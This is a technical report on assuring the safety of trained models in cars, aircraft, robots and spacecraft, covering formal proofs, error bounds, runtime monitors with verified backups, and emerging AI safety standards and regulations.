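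For cameras, researchers have tried to define the set of images indirectly. In one group of competition problems, a network steers a taxiing aircraft using camera images. The researchers placed a second network in front of it to generate the runway view from the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two numbers representing other variations in the scene. The combined network has only four inputs, so engineers can write properties such as "for every position within this range, the steering command stays within these limits". Nine tools solved all 60 problems.

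The proof then covers every image that the drawing network can produce. These may not include everything the real camera will see, because the drawing network also learnt from examples. If it never draws a puddle that reflects the sky, the proof does not cover such puddles. Simulation testing has the same weakness, but the proof leaves no untested cases within the simulated world.

For now, proofs can supply only part of the evidence that a perception system is safe. The NASA report *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) lists formal checking of properties alongside evidence about requirements, data and measured performance, but does not specify how much of each is enough.

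### Bounds on errors with new inputs

A generalisation bound is a different kind of mathematical guarantee, one that needs no definition of a person. It limits how much worse a model can do on new inputs than on its training examples. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight control software, studied such guarantees in two joint projects. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) report on the second in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*. They want the guarantees to be used in the aircraft's safety assessment, together with monitoring during operation.

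A simple textbook bound shows how loose these guarantees can be. Let *H* be the set of all networks that training could produce and *n* the number of independent training examples. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, every network in *H* satisfies

$$\text{true error}\le\text{training error}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln|H|+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

A network with *k* parameters of 32 bits each can take at most 2<sup>32*k*</sup> forms. For a network the size of ACAS Xu's, with 13,000 parameters, the natural logarithm of that number, ln|*H*|, is about 288,000. A million training examples then limit the gap between training error and true error to 38 percentage points at 99% confidence, and reducing it to one point would take 1.4 billion examples. For an image network with 25 million parameters, a million examples give a limit of more than 1,600 percentage points, which is meaningless because no error rate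 can exceed 100%.

The bound is loose because it has to hold for every network that training could have produced, including ones that only memorise the examples. Bounds that account for how training works can be much tighter. But a separate test set usually gives a better bound with far less effort, because the developers fix the network before testing it and the term ln|*H*| disappears. A million independent test examples limit the gap between measured and true error to about 0.15 percentage points at the same confidence. Cima and colleagues warn that choosing the best of several models on one test set can invalidate the guarantee, so developers have to control such comparisons carefully.

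Even 0.15 percentage points is 1.5 errors per thousand inputs, far too many for the strictest safety targets. The guarantee also covers only the average error on inputs from the same distribution as the examples. Cima and colleagues call it essential to check during operation that inputs still come from that distribution. In the robot cell, they would not during a week of maintenance with more crouching workers.

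## Can a rule-based monitor make an unverified model safe?

Developers who cannot prove that a model is safe can surround it with simpler components they can verify. Engineers call this runtime assurance. A monitor checks the system as it runs, and a backup takes over before the model can cause harm.

The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s. It combines a capable but unverified main controller, a simple verified backup, a monitor and a switch. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) explains that developers certify the backup and the monitor's decision logic in advance, and the main controller can remain uncertified.

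### One cycle, ten times a second

Suppose a trained model is driving a car towards a wall, and the backup can only brake. The system repeats three steps every tenth of a second.

1. The model proposes a command, such as "accelerate".
2. The monitor predicts the car's position and speed at the next check if the car obeys.
3. If the backup could still stop the car from there, the switch passes the model's command on. Otherwise it passes on the backup's command.

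*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) expresses this as a formula, which in slightly simplified notation is

$$u_{\text{actual}}=\begin{cases}u_{\text{model}} & \text{if } \phi(x,u_{\text{model}})\in C_S\\ u_{\text{backup}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here *x* is the current state (position and speed), *u* is a command, *φ* predicts the next state, and *C<sub>S</sub>* is the set of states from which the backup can still prevent harm. A car can be outside this set before anything has visibly gone wrong. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour, when no controller can prevent the crash.

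For the car, the switching condition is a braking distance. Let *v* be its speed, *a* the greatest acceleration the model can command, *b* the deceleration when the backup brakes, and *Δ* the longest time that can pass before the brakes take hold. The monitor may pass a command on only if the distance to the wall is at least

$$d_{\min}=v\Delta+\tfrac12 a\Delta^2+\frac{(v+a\Delta)^2}{2b}$$

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), can accelerate at 2 m/s² and brakes at 5 m/s². The next check is 0.1 seconds away and the brakes take 0.4 seconds to respond, so *Δ* is 0.5 seconds. The car then needs 10 + 0.25 + 44.1 = 54.35 metres to stop.

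If the model accelerates when the wall is 55 metres away, the monitor allows it. A tenth of a second later the wall is 52.99 metres away, but the faster car now needs 55.3 metres, so the backup takes over. The car stops 65 centimetres from the wall. A monitor that intervened only at the simple braking distance, *v*²/2*b* = 40 metres, would let the car hit the wall at about 38 km/h.

The calculation depends on an accurate value for *b*. On ice, the brakes might decelerate the car at only 1 m/s², and it would need 231 metres. Hobbs and colleagues warn that safety guarantees no longer hold when the real system differs significantly from the model of its motion.

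Few systems have such a simple formula for the safe set. Designers sometimes approximate it with a fixed ellipsoid, which a small computer can check quickly. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), this approximation is conservative for systems with complicated dynamics, so the backup takes over in many situations the main controller could have handled.

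The backup can also be hard to verify. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces advance verification of the backup with checks during operation. The monitor passes on a command only if it confirms that the backup has a specific plan that would keep the system safe afterwards. Otherwise, the system carries out the last plan that passed. In one case study, neural networks kept a group of simulated F-16 aircraft from colliding, although the networks occasionally issued unsafe commands.

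Some monitors adjust a command instead of replacing it. If the model commands an acceleration of 2 m/s² and the car can safely accelerate at 0.5 m/s² at most, the monitor passes on 0.5 m/s². This gives a smoother ride than suddenly switching to full braking.

### An automatic rescue over Arizona

In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The turn became a dive, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, flying nearby, was shouting at him over the radio to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled the nose up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs and colleagues, who describe the incident, note that the US Air Force had begun fitting the system less than two years earlier.

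The unverified controller in this case was a human pilot. Auto GCAS only had to determine where the aircraft was heading and whether it could still pull up, not why he was diving, so it would have worked the same way if a neural network had been flying.

The aviation standard for this kind of design is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), also known as F3269. Its authors wrote it mainly for unmanned aircraft and use ground collision avoidance as an example. The part that nobody has verified can be a machine learning model, a component from the car industry or any other function developed outside aviation's usual rules. Four other parts must meet whatever level of assurance the aircraft's safety assessment requires:

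- The input manager checks incoming data before the other parts use them. For example, it can reject a position that jumps half a kilometre in a tenth of a second.
- The safety monitor compares the aircraft's behaviour with a threshold set inside the true safety limit, so that there is time to react.
- The recovery function steers the aircraft back to safety.
- The switch selects whose commands the aircraft follows, and can return control to the unverified function once its behaviour is acceptable again.

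A rule-based monitor protects the system only when it can detect the danger and a recovery function can deal with it. A drone's monitor might correctly predict a collision with a hill, but a recovery function that makes the drone climb is useless if the motor has stopped.

ASTM also intends to let developers upgrade the unverified function after certification with few changes to the approval. This would remove much of the retesting needed after each model update, provided the monitor catches the new model's errors.

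### How much safety does a monitor add?

Suppose a model makes a dangerous error once in 100 hours, and the monitor misses one such error in 10,000. If the backup always works, the hazard rate is

$$10^{-2}\times10^{-4}=10^{-6}\ \text{per hour},$$

which is on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2. The second figure has to be the monitor's miss rate *when the model has made an error*, which can be much higher than its average miss rate. If both use the same camera, glare that hides a person from the model may also hide that person from the monitor. Suppose the monitor therefore misses one in ten of the model's errors. The hazard rate is then 10<sup>-3</sup> per hour, a thousand times higher. This is a common-cause failure, and a monitor that performed well in tests of its own could still suffer from it.

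The backup can also fail. If *λ* is the model's dangerous error rate, *m* the share of those errors that the monitor misses and *r* the probability that the backup fails when called on, then

$$\text{hazard rate}=\lambda\,[\,m+(1-m)\,r\,]$$

With the original monitor and a backup that fails once in 1,000 attempts, the hazard rate is 1.1 × 10<sup>-5</sup> per hour, eleven times the rate with a perfect backup. Improving the monitor would barely reduce this rate, because more than nine-tenths of the remaining risk comes from the backup.

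The hazard rate still depends on the model's own error rate, *λ*. If an update made the model err ten times as often, the hazard rate would also rise tenfold, even with the same monitor and backup. Hobbs and colleagues therefore say that runtime assurance should add to some existing confidence in the main controller, not replace it.

To show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses fewer than one model error in 10,000, developers need to observe about 30,000 model errors without a miss. If the model makes one error per 100 hours of normal service, that takes three million hours. Developers can test faster by deliberately feeding the monitor unsafe commands, and if its logic is simple enough, they can prove that it rejects all of them. But neither method shows how often glare or dirt will mislead the model and the monitor together.

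### The price of caution

A monitor that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If each check has a false-alarm probability of 10<sup>-5</sup>, the monitor will raise 0.36 false alarms an hour, or about one needless stop every three hours.

For the robot arm, false alarms mean lost production. On a motorway, they could be worse than the problem the monitor is meant to solve. If one needless emergency stop in 10,000 led to a serious crash, false alarms would cause 3.6 × 10<sup>-5</sup> crashes per hour, 36 times the hazard rate of 10<sup>-6</sup> calculated above.

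The designers could require two alarms in a row before a stop. This would delay each stop by a tenth of a second, or two metres of travel at 20 metres per second. If false alarms were independent, it would reduce needless stops to one in about 280,000 hours. But false alarms often have causes that last for several checks, such as a cloud of steam or a reflection, and waiting for a second alarm would prevent few of the stops these cause.

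Fraunhofer IKS's *Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (2026) describes a test of this trade-off for the technology company Hitachi. A model had learnt by trial and error to move a simulated robot arm to a target while a worker entered the same space in various ways. The researchers added several protective measures and ran 10,000 scenarios. Each measure made the system safer, and all of them together made it safer still. However, the measures sometimes intervened when the model would have completed the scenario safely without them. The institute considers the lost productivity acceptable but gives no figures, so other manufacturers cannot easily judge whether they would agree.

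An override can also be dangerous when its software works as specified, as happened with the A320's braking logic in Warsaw and with MCAS on the 737 MAX. Auto GCAS can override a pilot too, so its developers need good evidence that it will not pull up at the wrong moment.

### What does the monitor have to recognise?

Monitors work best for limits on physical quantities that ordinary sensors can measure. They work less well when a safety rule refers to people, vehicles or other things that only a trained model can recognise.

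| Safety rule | What the monitor needs to know | Learnt perception needed? |
|---|---|---|
| The arm never presses harder than a set force | Reading from a force sensor | No |
| The drone stays inside a permitted area | Its position and a stored boundary | No |
| The aircraft does not fly into the ground | Its position, altitude and speed, and a terrain map | No |
| The arm stops if anything comes within one metre | Distances from a laser scanner | No |
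| The arm stops for people but not for vehicles | What kind of object has come near | Yes |
| The car gives way to someone about to cross | Where people are and what they are likely to do | Yes |

*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) examines an automated parking system with an emergency brake that acts whenever an obstacle is within a critical distance. Engineers can easily verify that rule, but the brake relies on a neural network to detect the obstacle. If the network misses a pedestrian, the brake won't activate, even though its rule is implemented correctly.

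The monitor usually cannot detect this. In a test, people have already labelled the images, so developers can count the misses. *Science of Safe AI* points out that no such ground truth is available during operation, which limits what any run-time monitor can check.

A monitor also protects only the property it checks. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that existing filters for vehicles focus on collisions, road boundaries and individual manoeuvres. A vehicle could pass all of these checks and still use so much energy on detours that it could not complete its route. This may be dangerous if the vehicle is an ambulance rather than a delivery van.

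### Mobileye's rules for keeping a distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Mobileye published in 2017, applies the same idea to traffic. It turns five common-sense rules into mathematics: keep a safe distance from the car in front, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on your right of way, be careful where you cannot see well, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another. A planner, which may be a trained model, proposes a manoeuvre, and the rules determine whether the car may carry it out.

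The safe following distance resembles the formula for the wall, except that the car in front also needs some distance to stop. If it is travelling at *v<sub>f</sub>* and can brake at no more than *b<sub>f</sub>*, the required gap is

$$d_{\min}=v\Delta+\tfrac12 a\Delta^2+\frac{(v+a\Delta)^2}{2b}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}$$

or zero if this is negative. With the same numbers as before, and a car in front that is also travelling at 20 metres per second and can brake at up to 8 m/s², the gap is 54.35 − 25 = 29.35 metres.

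This distance depends heavily on assumptions about braking. If worn tyres reduced the rear car's deceleration from 5 to 3 m/s², it would need a gap of almost 59 metres. Engineers could always assume the worst case, but other drivers would keep moving into such a large gap, and the car would have to fall back each time.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) make a more basic criticism in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. They point out that RSS uses the same model of the world as the system it guards. If that system has missed the car in front, the formula has no distance to check. RSS can therefore stop the planner from driving too close to a detected object, but it cannot correct perception errors. Mobileye relies on its two separate sensor channels for that.

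The rules also define safety partly in terms of blame. A car that follows them should not *cause* a crash, but it can still be in one if another driver breaks them. This definition makes a proof possible, since no car can guarantee that nobody will hit it. But a regulator who counts deaths will still want to know how many crashes remain.

### Detecting unfamiliar conditions

Engineers can also monitor the model's inputs with novelty detectors and operational-domain detectors, and switch to the backup when the model is unlikely to handle them correctly. The National Academies explain that neither kind of detector is perfect, because a novelty detector can miss features that the network does not represent and a domain detector may itself rely on a trained model.

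Parts of a domain detector can be conventional. In the committee's example of a car approved only for motorways in daytime and good weather, satellite positioning can confirm that the car is on a motorway. Recognising fog or rain requires computer vision. The committee wants developers to train that part on examples that "surround" the domain, covering every way of leaving it, such as fog, snow, dusk and the wrong kind of road. Developers can test the result fairly directly, but the test relies on the examples resembling the departures that will occur in service.

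Novelty detectors are harder to evaluate. The committee suggests training the detector on increasingly many known kinds of novelty, measuring its error rate on other kinds each time, and extrapolating the curve. If it misses 20% of unfamiliar objects after training on 10 kinds, 14% after 20 and 10% after 40, developers might expect it to miss about 7% after 80. But if all those kinds were road vehicles, developers couldn't rely on the curve to predict whether the detector would catch a horse.

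False alarms are a particular problem because real novelty is rare. Suppose one image in 100,000 shows something unfamiliar, and the detector catches 95% of these but raises a false alarm on one ordinary image in 1,000. Only about 1% of its alarms are then genuine. At ten images a second, it raises a false alarm every 100 seconds on average, which is far too often to stop a car each time.

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance instead define the domain through measurable quantities, such as rainfall, visibility in metres, brightness and speed. They refine the limits with a decision tree, which learns simple if-then rules from simulated drives. Under one of these rules, the car is outside its domain when the sun is low and the vehicle's lighting is brighter than about 60 lux. That seems backwards, and an engineer would want an explanation before using the rule. Because the rule is written out, someone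 can notice the oddity, which is much harder with a neural network.

### A cage for a lunar lander

Europe's space agencies and industry recommend a similar arrangement, called a safety cage, in ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024). The cage is a set of rules that intervene while there is still time to avoid a catastrophic state. They can block a change, such as opening a valve, or force one, such as switching off a heater.

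The handbook's main example is a model that estimates a lander's height above the Moon so that the lander can fire its engines at the right time. Firing too late means a crash, while firing too early may only waste fuel. The cage runs a conventional height calculation alongside the model and compares the two estimates. If they disagree, it checks whether the model's input resembles its training data before selecting which estimate to use.

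This catches large errors but not small ones. The handbook assumes that the model is more precise than the conventional calculation, since otherwise there would be no reason to use it. Suppose the conventional method is accurate to within 50 metres. The cage then has to tolerate disagreements of about that size, so it could not distinguish a correct model reading of 60 metres from one that was 40 metres too high. It would offer little protection near the surface, where precision matters most.

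ECSS advises developers, "Do not mitigate ML with more ML", because a second trained model can add failures. It also recommends that the cage and the model share as little hardware as possible for fairly critical functions, and it excludes the most critical class of software. ECSS acknowledges that cages limit what the model can do, and expects better verification methods to eventually make some cages unnecessary.

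### Contracts for language-model agents

An AI agent that plans in ordinary language can fail in more ways than a car's controller can. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes three successive layers of safeguards for such agents. Each layer has a contract that states what the layer assumes and what it then guarantees with some probability, and one layer's guarantee is the next layer's assumption.

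In their example, a carer asks a robot to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before three o'clock, check on the residents, bring water if needed and avoid disturbing anyone's rest. The user layer checks the robot's plan against this request and the home's policies, so it would reject a plan that left out the water. The operational layer checks the plan against current conditions. It blocks the visit to Room 15 because a clinical procedure is under way there, and limits the robot's speed in a dim corridor. The functional layer controls movement and force from moment to moment, and stops the robot if a resident steps in front of it.

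Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single filter can do all this, because the necessary information becomes available at different times. For example, nobody can tell from the written plan whether a resident will step into the corridor. This is a convincing argument for checking at several stages, although one component could do more than one of the checks.

If *p*<sub>U</sub>, *p*<sub>O</sub> and *p*<sub>F</sub> are the probabilities that the three layers keep their guarantees, then

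$$\Pr(\text{safe})\ge p_U+p_O+p_F-2$$

Each layer checks something different, so all three have to work. If each works 99.9% of the time, the system is guaranteed to work at least 99.7% of the time. For the system to fail on no more than one plan in 10,000, each layer could fail on only about one in 30,000.

This bound holds even if one language model underlies several layers and makes them fail together. Overlapping failures would affect fewer plans in total than separate ones. The paper also gives a formula meant to tighten the bound by adding back the probabilities that two layers fail together, but the formula overstates safety when all three fail together. If a shared model made all three layers fail on the same 1% of plans, the formula would put safety at 100%, although the true figure would be 99%.

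The probabilities are hard to estimate. Each step of an agent's work depends on the previous ones, so the steps are not independent samples, and developers have to collect new data whenever the underlying model changes. The functional layer can use conventional monitoring of speed and force, but the user layer requires judging whether a plan does what someone meant, and no conventional check exists for that.

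### Should conventional software guard every AI?

Bloomfield and Rushby make the general case for guards. Assuring a critical component traditionally requires understanding how it works and how it fails, which they consider infeasible for trained models. They therefore argue that developers should trust the AI as little as possible and protect the system with several simpler layers, some of them conventional software backed by strong evidence. In a later paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they summarise this as pursuing the "safe use of AI" instead of "safe AI".

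The approach is especially attractive when an answer is easier to check than to find. An AI might take hours to work out a railway timetable, but a short conventional program can confirm that no two trains occupy the same stretch of track at the same time. Nobody needs to understand how the AI produced the timetable, provided the program checks every condition that matters.

Bloomfield and Rushby accept that many guards have to use AI. A guard for a self-driving car, for example, has to perceive other vehicles, and they suggest using a different kind of AI from the main system for this. They want such guards to be "demonstrably more reliable" than the systems they monitor. To demonstrate this, developers need to measure how often the guard fails on the main system's errors, which is difficult for the reasons given earlier.

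The usual reply is that a guard limits what the AI may do. If a guard can approve only actions that conventional software can evaluate, it will block some good actions that only the AI could have found. Bensalem and colleagues concede that an extremely cautious layer could make an agent safe by blocking everything. The light curtain has a milder form of this problem because it stops the arm for every delivery vehicle.

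Designers can often reduce these interruptions by giving the guard control only where an error would be dangerous. In the robot cell, a person can cover 0.8 metres before the arm stops. A conventional laser scanner could therefore stop the arm for anything within, say, one metre of its reach, and the camera's detector could determine whether the arm slows for objects farther away. If the detector mistook a person for a vehicle, the scanner would still stop the arm in time. Vehicles could pass at a distance without interrupting work, but any that had to come within a metre to deliver parts would still stop the arm.

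## What do standards and laws now accept as evidence for AI?

Most standards for safety-critical software were written before anyone planned to put a trained model in a safety function. Standards bodies and regulators have since published or drafted additions for AI. Most of these rely on evidence about how developers specified, trained, tested and monitored a model, and few set a failure rate that the model must meet.

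The documents differ in how binding they are. A standard is voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a customer requires it, although a manufacturer that departs from the usual standard has to convince the regulator some other way. Standards bodies also publish technical specifications and publicly available specifications, which need less agreement and serve as provisional standards. Their technical reports contain information but no requirements.

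### Three classes of AI technology

The second edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, contains almost nothing about AI. Its list of software techniques advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. According to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report usually called TR 5469, some international standards explicitly forbid AI. The report proposes three classes instead of a general ban:

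- Class I: developers can build and review the technology using existing functional safety standards.
- Class II: existing standards are not enough, but developers can identify additional requirements and methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction.
- Class III: existing standards are not enough, and nobody knows additional methods that would be.

The class depends on how well people can check the technology, not on whether it is called AI. In the full text, which the Bureau of Indian Standards has adopted as an Indian standard, a simple linear model can be class I if engineers set its parameters by hand. A model that learnt its parameters from data can also be class I if engineers can analyse and verify them afterwards. A decision tree with a few readable learnt rules about rainfall and visibility might qualify.

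One product can contain components of several classes. The program libraries that multiply and add the numbers in a neural network are class I, because reviewers can check them like any other code. The trained network is more likely to be class II or III.

The boundary between classes II and III is a matter of judgement. It depends on the "necessary" risk reduction, so extra testing and monitoring might be enough for a person detector in a SIL 1 function but not in a SIL 3 function. The boundary also changes as methods improve.

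### What the model does in the system

TR 5469 combines the class with a usage level, which describes how the technology can affect safety. The levels might apply to the robot cell as follows.

| Level | Role of the AI technology | Example in the robot cell |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make its decisions | A camera detector stops the arm |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but makes no decisions for it | A model looks for early signs of a fault in the light curtain |
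| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make automated decisions | An AI tool writes the curtain's logic |
| B2 | Used only in development, with no automated decisions | An AI tool suggests extra test cases |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A detector slows the arm for distant people, so the laser scanner has to stop it less often |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A model schedules deliveries on a separate computer |

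Developers can use existing methods for class I at every level, and for any class at level D. Class II needs additional requirements at levels A1 to C, and class III has no known route at those levels. A model may continue to learn in service only at level D.

A Level C model is outside the safety function but can still change how often that function has to act. Suppose an AI controller adjusts the flame of the gas burner and makes it go out five times a year instead of once every two years. To keep the risk tolerable, the shutdown function, which contains no AI, must then fail on at most 0.02% of demands instead of 0.2%.

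### A standard with an unfinished companion

The third edition of IEC 61508 adopts the three classes under the name "software technology classes". IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the draft of Part 1, covers class I without further conditions. It covers class II only together with ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification still in preparation, and leaves out class III.

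A note in the draft allows developers to apply SILs to the *hardware* that runs software of any class. A supplier could therefore sell a processor assessed for SIL 3, and a customer could run a class III detector on it. The SIL 3 assessment would cover the processor's failures but provide no evidence about how many people the detector misses.

The draft of Part 3, on software, lists all three classes in its scope. But IEC (2025) limits Part 3 to citing outside guidance on AI, and developers may use Part 3 only with Part 1. Part 3's longer list of classes therefore probably does not provide a route for class III.

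Voting on Part 1 closed on 13 November 2026. IEC (2026) gives no result and lists the edition as still in development. Its summary of changes still refers to software technology classes and outside guidance, so the draft's general approach has survived. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

TS 22440 is supposed to supply the missing methods. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the first part of TS 22440 contains requirements for AI inside a safety function, for conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, and for AI tools that help develop safety functions. BSI says a joint group with experts from the international committees for AI and for functional safety is writing the specification.

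The committee-draft vote on the third part, which contains examples, closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. Further stages normally follow such a vote, so IEC 61508 could appear before its companion is complete. The standard would then cover a manufacturer's class II component only in combination with an unpublished text, and assessors would have to work from drafts, TR 5469 or their own judgement.

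### Learning assurance, step by step

Aviation has the most detailed process for trained models, which EASA introduced with Daedalean in 2020 and calls learning assurance. Engineers often draw conventional development as a V that runs down from requirements to code and up through testing. Learning assurance inserts a second V for data and training, making the diagram a W.

EASA's concept paper on machine learning, whose second issue appeared in 2024, develops the process. Pai's detector for no-entry signs can illustrate it.

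1. The developers define the function and its operational domain. For the detector, this includes the distance from which it has to see a sign, the aircraft's taxiing speed, the types of sign, the light and the weather.
2. They write requirements for the data, then collect and label images that meet them. They divide these images into a training set, a validation set for choosing between versions of the model, and a test set that they keep aside.
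3. They train the model and record the network's design, the settings and the data they used, so that someone else can review or repeat the work.
4. They verify the trained model on the test set. They measure its performance and check that it copes with new images and with disturbances such as sensor noise.
5. They implement the model on the aircraft's computer and verify it again, because the conversion can change its answers.
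6. They monitor the detector in service for worse performance, changed inputs and unexpected behaviour.

Step 5 is easy to underestimate. Developers often shrink a network by storing its parameters with fewer digits, which can change its answers. Suppose the original detector misses the sign in 10% of images, and the smaller version gives a different answer on 3%. The smaller version could then miss the sign in up to 13% of images, more than the 12.4% at which Pai's calculation breaks even.

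The process replaces some of the traceability lost in training. If a detector must recognise signs in fog, developers can trace that requirement to the foggy images in the training and test sets, though not to particular parameters. An assessor can then check whether the developers considered fog, how many foggy images they collected and how the detector performed on them.

This works only for conditions that someone listed in step 1. In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) describes research into practical ways to assess generalisation, robustness and data completeness. It calls these topics "central to making AI assurance practicable". The evidence in earlier sections was weakest on these same topics.

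EASA wants the effort to match the risk and the degree of reliance on the AI. An AI tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. This would favour an AI that writes proofs for a separate checker. An organisation that relies on the output without such a check has to qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

### Aviation's rules are still in draft

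EASA classifies AI systems by how much they involve people. Level 0 systems collect and analyze information automatically without influencing decisions. Level 1 systems assist people, as the sign detector does when it warns the crew. Level 2 systems act automatically under human oversight, and level 3 systems work with little or no real-time human intervention.

The concept papers are guidance. EASA took the first step towards rules on 10 November 2025, when it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation (NPA 2025-07). Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported a three-month consultation and a second proposal, planned for 2026, that would apply the framework to each branch of aviation. EASA's September 2026 paper lists the first proposal among its recent work but not the second.

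EASA has also proposed a third issue of its concept paper, and comments closed on 12 August 2026. According to EASA (2026), the new issue adds level 3 systems, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and symbolic AI (which uses explicit rules or knowledge). These subjects are therefore further from becoming rules than level 1 assistance systems.

Regulators can approve an individual aircraft before general rules exist by writing a special condition, an extra requirement for a design with unusual features. *Trustworthiness of machine learning based systems*, a special condition from the UK Civil Aviation Authority, finds the existing specifications for small aeroplanes inadequate for machine learning. It relies on EASA's framework, which combines a trustworthiness analysis, learning assurance, explainability and measures against the remaining risk.

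The US regulator, the FAA, has moved more cautiously. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. The FAA favours starting with applications where failures have mild consequences and building on industry standards. It also advises against describing AI as if it were a person, partly so that responsibility stays with the people and companies involved. The roadmap is a plan, so a manufacturer cannot show compliance with it.

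ED-324/ARP6983, a joint draft from EUROCAE and SAE International, is the industry standard that both regulators could use. Its target date is 31 December 2026. It focuses on models that developers train with labelled examples before use, and it excludes continued learning in flight. A regulator would still have to recognise the finished document before manufacturers could rely on it for approval.

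### What a car's safety case must contain

Since 2011, carmakers have had a standard for broken components, ISO 26262, but it did not cover functions that perform badly when nothing has broken. ISO 21448 (2022) covers these cases, like that of the Cruise car, which failed to recognise what its side camera showed.

The standard divides driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers test the known hazardous situations and improve the design until the remaining risk is acceptable. They also search for unknown hazardous situations, for example by driving on public roads or generating unusual scenes in simulation. They must set acceptance criteria in advance, but the standard does not prescribe a universal failure rate.

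ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends both standards to AI. Developers must derive safety requirements for the AI system, manage the data throughout its life, analyse possible errors and support the result with a structured safety argument. It is a publicly available specification, so carmakers are using a provisional text. ISO (2026) lists proposals from February 2026 for two more documents in the series, one on definitions and concepts and one on general requirements.

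UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, is organised around the safety case. It applies to vehicles and other products that operate without a person supervising them. The safety case has to cover the operational design domain, hazards, the machine learning and its data, ordinary hardware and software, interaction with people, maintenance, and how the developers will learn from operation. An independent assessor has to evaluate the case.

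Suppose a company claims that its car detects pedestrians well enough in daylight. Its evidence might include a test result and a description of how it chose the test scenes. Test reports alone are not a safety case, so the company must also give an argument for why the result supports the claim, including why the scenes resemble real streets.

The company also needs indicators that could show the claim to be wrong. If the case assumes that the car misses at most one pedestrian in 10,000, the company has to look for misses in service. Five misses among 10,000 pedestrians would be strong evidence against the assumption, since a car that misses one in 10,000 on average would have less than a 0.4% chance of missing five or more. The company would then have to correct the car, restrict where it drives or revise the case.

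UL 4600 lets developers choose the technology and set the numerical criteria, so one standard can cover very different vehicles. But an assessor can more easily check whether a company justified its criteria than whether those criteria were strict enough, so public authorities still have to decide what risk is acceptable.

### Trains and factory machines

Railway software in Europe follows EN 50716, which in 2023 replaced an older standard that advised against using AI to correct faults at any safety integrity level (SIL). A draft amendment on AI is in preparation. Until standards bodies adopt it, a supplier of a trained obstacle detector has to build much of the safety argument for the trained part without a method designed for railways.

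The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which covers factory machines, takes effect on 20 January 2027. Manufacturers may assess many machines themselves. But if a safety component has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, an independent body approved by a national authority must take part in the assessment. The same rule applies to a machine with such a system built in, but only to the assessment of that system.

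The regulation does not define "self-evolving". The Munich detector changed during training but stays fixed once installed. On a narrow reading, the duty would cover only models that keep learning after installation, which hardly any safety engineer would accept in a safety function. On a broad reading, the duty would cover any model whose behaviour came from training, including the detector. A manufacturer that wrongly chose the narrow reading would have sold its machines without the required assessment.

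The regulation also requires machines with self-evolving control systems to stay within their defined task and area of movement. Manufacturers must make it possible to record data about safety-related decisions and keep it for a year. A conventional monitor can help meet these requirements. The independent assessment still needs technical criteria for the learnt part, and TS 22440 could provide some of them.

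### High-risk duties under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes similar duties across many industries. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout each system's life, use relevant and sufficiently representative data, document the design, keep logs and make human oversight possible. They must also meet the robustness requirement in Article 15 and monitor the system after sale.

The Act requires developers to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they define in advance and that suit the system's purpose, but it sets no figures itself. If the developer of a person detector allowed one miss in 20, an assessor could reject that threshold only as unsuitable for the detector's purpose.

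The 2026 amendments postponed these duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for the uses listed in the third annex, which include safety components in road traffic management and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. They postponed the duties for AI embedded in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028.

Most of the AI Act's high-risk requirements do not apply directly to aircraft, cars and trains. Instead, the EU has to take these requirements into account when it writes rules under each sector's laws. EASA describes NPA 2025-07 as its response to this obligation. An aircraft manufacturer will therefore deal mainly with aviation rules, even where those rules come from the AI Act.

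### Approving a change before it happens

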